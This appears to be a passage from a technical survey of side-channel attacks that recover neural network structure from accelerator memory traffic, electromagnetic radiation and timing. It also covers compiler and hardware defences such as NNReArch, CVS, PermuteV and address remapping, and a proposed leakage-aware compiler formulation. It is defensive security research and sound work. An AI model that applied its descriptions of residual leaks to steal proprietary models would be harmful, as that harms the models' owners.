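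A more capable attacker would have an easier task than the number of possible orders suggests. Because the weights are readable, such an attacker might be able to test whether two pages belong together without assembling the whole model. The task would be even easier for someone who could watch the order in which the processor reads pages during inference, since the layers run in a known sequence. CloakLM is designed only to make theft cost more than training an equivalent model, not to guarantee secrecy against every attacker.

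When an accelerator's off-chip memory is encrypted, an attacker can't read the data but can still see every memory access. CloakLM's results don't show that moving feature maps around would hide a network's structure from this attacker.

### Compilers that try to reduce leakage

Luo, Duan and colleagues tested a compiler-based defence on VTA, the same open-source accelerator that the bandwidth attack used. Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, recorded the electromagnetic radiation from an FPGA and found that each convolution produced bursts of activity separated by pauses. They describe the duration of the whole layer as:

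duration = M × (N × w + S)

M is the number of bursts, N the number of spikes in a burst, w the width of a spike and S the length of a pause. The compiler can change all four by dividing the work differently. VTA handles 16 input channels at a time, so a layer with 256 channels produces 16 spikes per burst. If the compiler splits the channels into two groups, each burst has eight spikes.

A compiler can make different layers look alike by changing how it lays out feature maps. In one example, the first layer had a 14×14 input with 256 channels and 256 filters, and the second had a 28×28 input with 128 channels and 128 filters. Both used 3×3 filters and needed the same number of multiplications. With suitable tile choices, their active periods looked similar, and lengthening each pause in the first layer by about 0.35 milliseconds would remove the remaining difference.

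A schedule that hides a layer from a radiation probe can leave its memory trace almost unprotected. An observer of the memory bus could still tell these two layers apart by the sizes of their filters and inputs. At one byte per value, the first layer has 589,824 bytes of filters and a 50,176-byte input, while the second has 147,456 bytes of filters and a 100,352-byte input.

Luo and colleagues report that their defence doubled the attacker's effort while adding 3.06% to the running time. The overhead is low, but the gain is also small, because an attacker who can run the network any number of times would only have to work twice as long.

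*CVS* (Han, 2026), a work in progress presented in June, scores compiled programs by how easily an attacker could mistake one program's memory-bandwidth trace for another's. It stretches or compresses the time axis to align two traces, then compares their shapes. Using the score to guide two existing compilers, TVM and TensorRT, raised the attacker's error rate by 24% and added less than 5% to latency.

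The summary of the work doesn't give the original error rate or make clear whether 24% is a relative increase. If the attack originally made mistakes on 10% of layers, a relative increase would raise that to only 12.4%. Han found a rank correlation of −0.94 between the score and the attack's error rate, so the score predicts the success of the attacks in the study very well, but it may not do so for an attacker who also sees addresses.

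*PermuteV* (2025) combines a modified compiler with extra hardware in a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The compiler inserts instructions that let the hardware change the order of loops. The design protects against physical side channels such as radiation. Changing only the loop order on an accelerator would not hide the sizes of its arrays.

Mohammadi and colleagues list compiler optimisation among the things that make side-channel traces noisy and unpredictable. But their survey includes an attack that recovered optimised networks from timing on graphics processors, so optimisation alone is an unreliable defence.

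No compiler published in 2025 or 2026 appears to choose the addresses and sizes of feature maps to limit what an observer of off-chip memory can learn. The tested tools instead change schedules, bandwidth patterns or the placement of weights. A leakage-aware compiler that combines pinning, rounding and address choices is still only a proposal.

### Adding leakage to the compiler's task

Such a compiler would choose a mapping m and a feature map layout p together:

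minimise T(m, p) + λ · E(m, p)

subject to:

- leakage(m, p) ≤ ε
- buffer use at every moment ≤ B

T is latency and E is energy per inference. The weight λ sets how much extra latency the designer would accept to save one joule. B is the buffer's capacity and ε is the most leakage the designer will allow.

The buffer limit is the easier of the two constraints. In the worked example, pinning the second map leaves 122,880 bytes for everything else, which is enough for the small filters of the 1×1 layer. A layer with more filters might have to read some of its data again because the pinned map takes up buffer space, and the extra reads could cancel the saving. The compiler therefore has to choose the mapping and the layout together.

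*The Turbo-Charged Mapper* (2026) already makes part of this choice explicit through its "dataplacement", which specifies which tiles each level of memory holds. The tool reduces the number of mappings to search by up to 32 orders of magnitude and still guarantees an optimal one. But it optimizes for energy and latency, and a tool that rejects slow mappings early might reject the ones that leak least. Its guarantee would not automatically hold if the designer added a limit on leakage.

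Leakage is much harder to express as a number. One possible definition starts with a set of models that the attacker considers equally likely. If the set contains A models and N of them produce the same trace, seeing that trace reveals:

leakage = log₂(A / N) bits

If 64 of 1,024 possible models produce the same memory trace, an attacker who observes that trace learns 4 bits about which model is running. To limit this leak, the compiler would need to know how it would compile all the other models, because the number of models that share a trace depends on their layouts too. If it improved the layout of one model without changing the rest, that model could become the only one with its trace.

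The set is also uncertain, because it depends on which networks the attacker finds plausible, and some of those networks are more likely than others.

A compiler can usually estimate latency and energy by adding up the estimates for individual layers. It can't do this for leakage, because neighbouring layers share dimensions, so it has to assess the whole trace, which slows the search.

A compiler could instead optimise a simpler score, such as the error rate of one attack. That would make the problem manageable, but an attacker could learn to reverse the compiler's choices, as NeuroUnlock did with NeurObfuscator's.

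### Support from the hardware

Even a good layout would leave clues that only the hardware can remove. Address remapping could scatter each feature map in memory and hide the address gaps between its rows. The hardware could use a new remapping key for feature maps in every inference, because the accelerator rewrites those maps each time anyway. Changing the addresses of the filters would mean moving all of them, which is about 138 megabytes of data for VGG-16 at one byte per weight. Even with remapping, the read-after-write dependencies of every feature map that goes off the chip would remain visible.

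The compiler's choice of addresses doesn't change how long the arithmetic takes, and in the worked example the attacker used that time to find the pinned map's width. Traffic shaping would have to hide the timing, including the total running time.

The hardware also has to keep the build's settings secret, including the amount of padding and which feature maps are pinned. NeuroPlug stores its noise settings in the encrypted model file, and a compiler could store the build's settings the same way. The compiled program would need protection too. Luo and colleagues explain that VTA loads its instructions from DRAM, so an observer who could read them would learn the layout directly. Even if the instructions were encrypted, the number and timing of instruction reads could still show where a layer begins, unless the hardware shaped those reads too.
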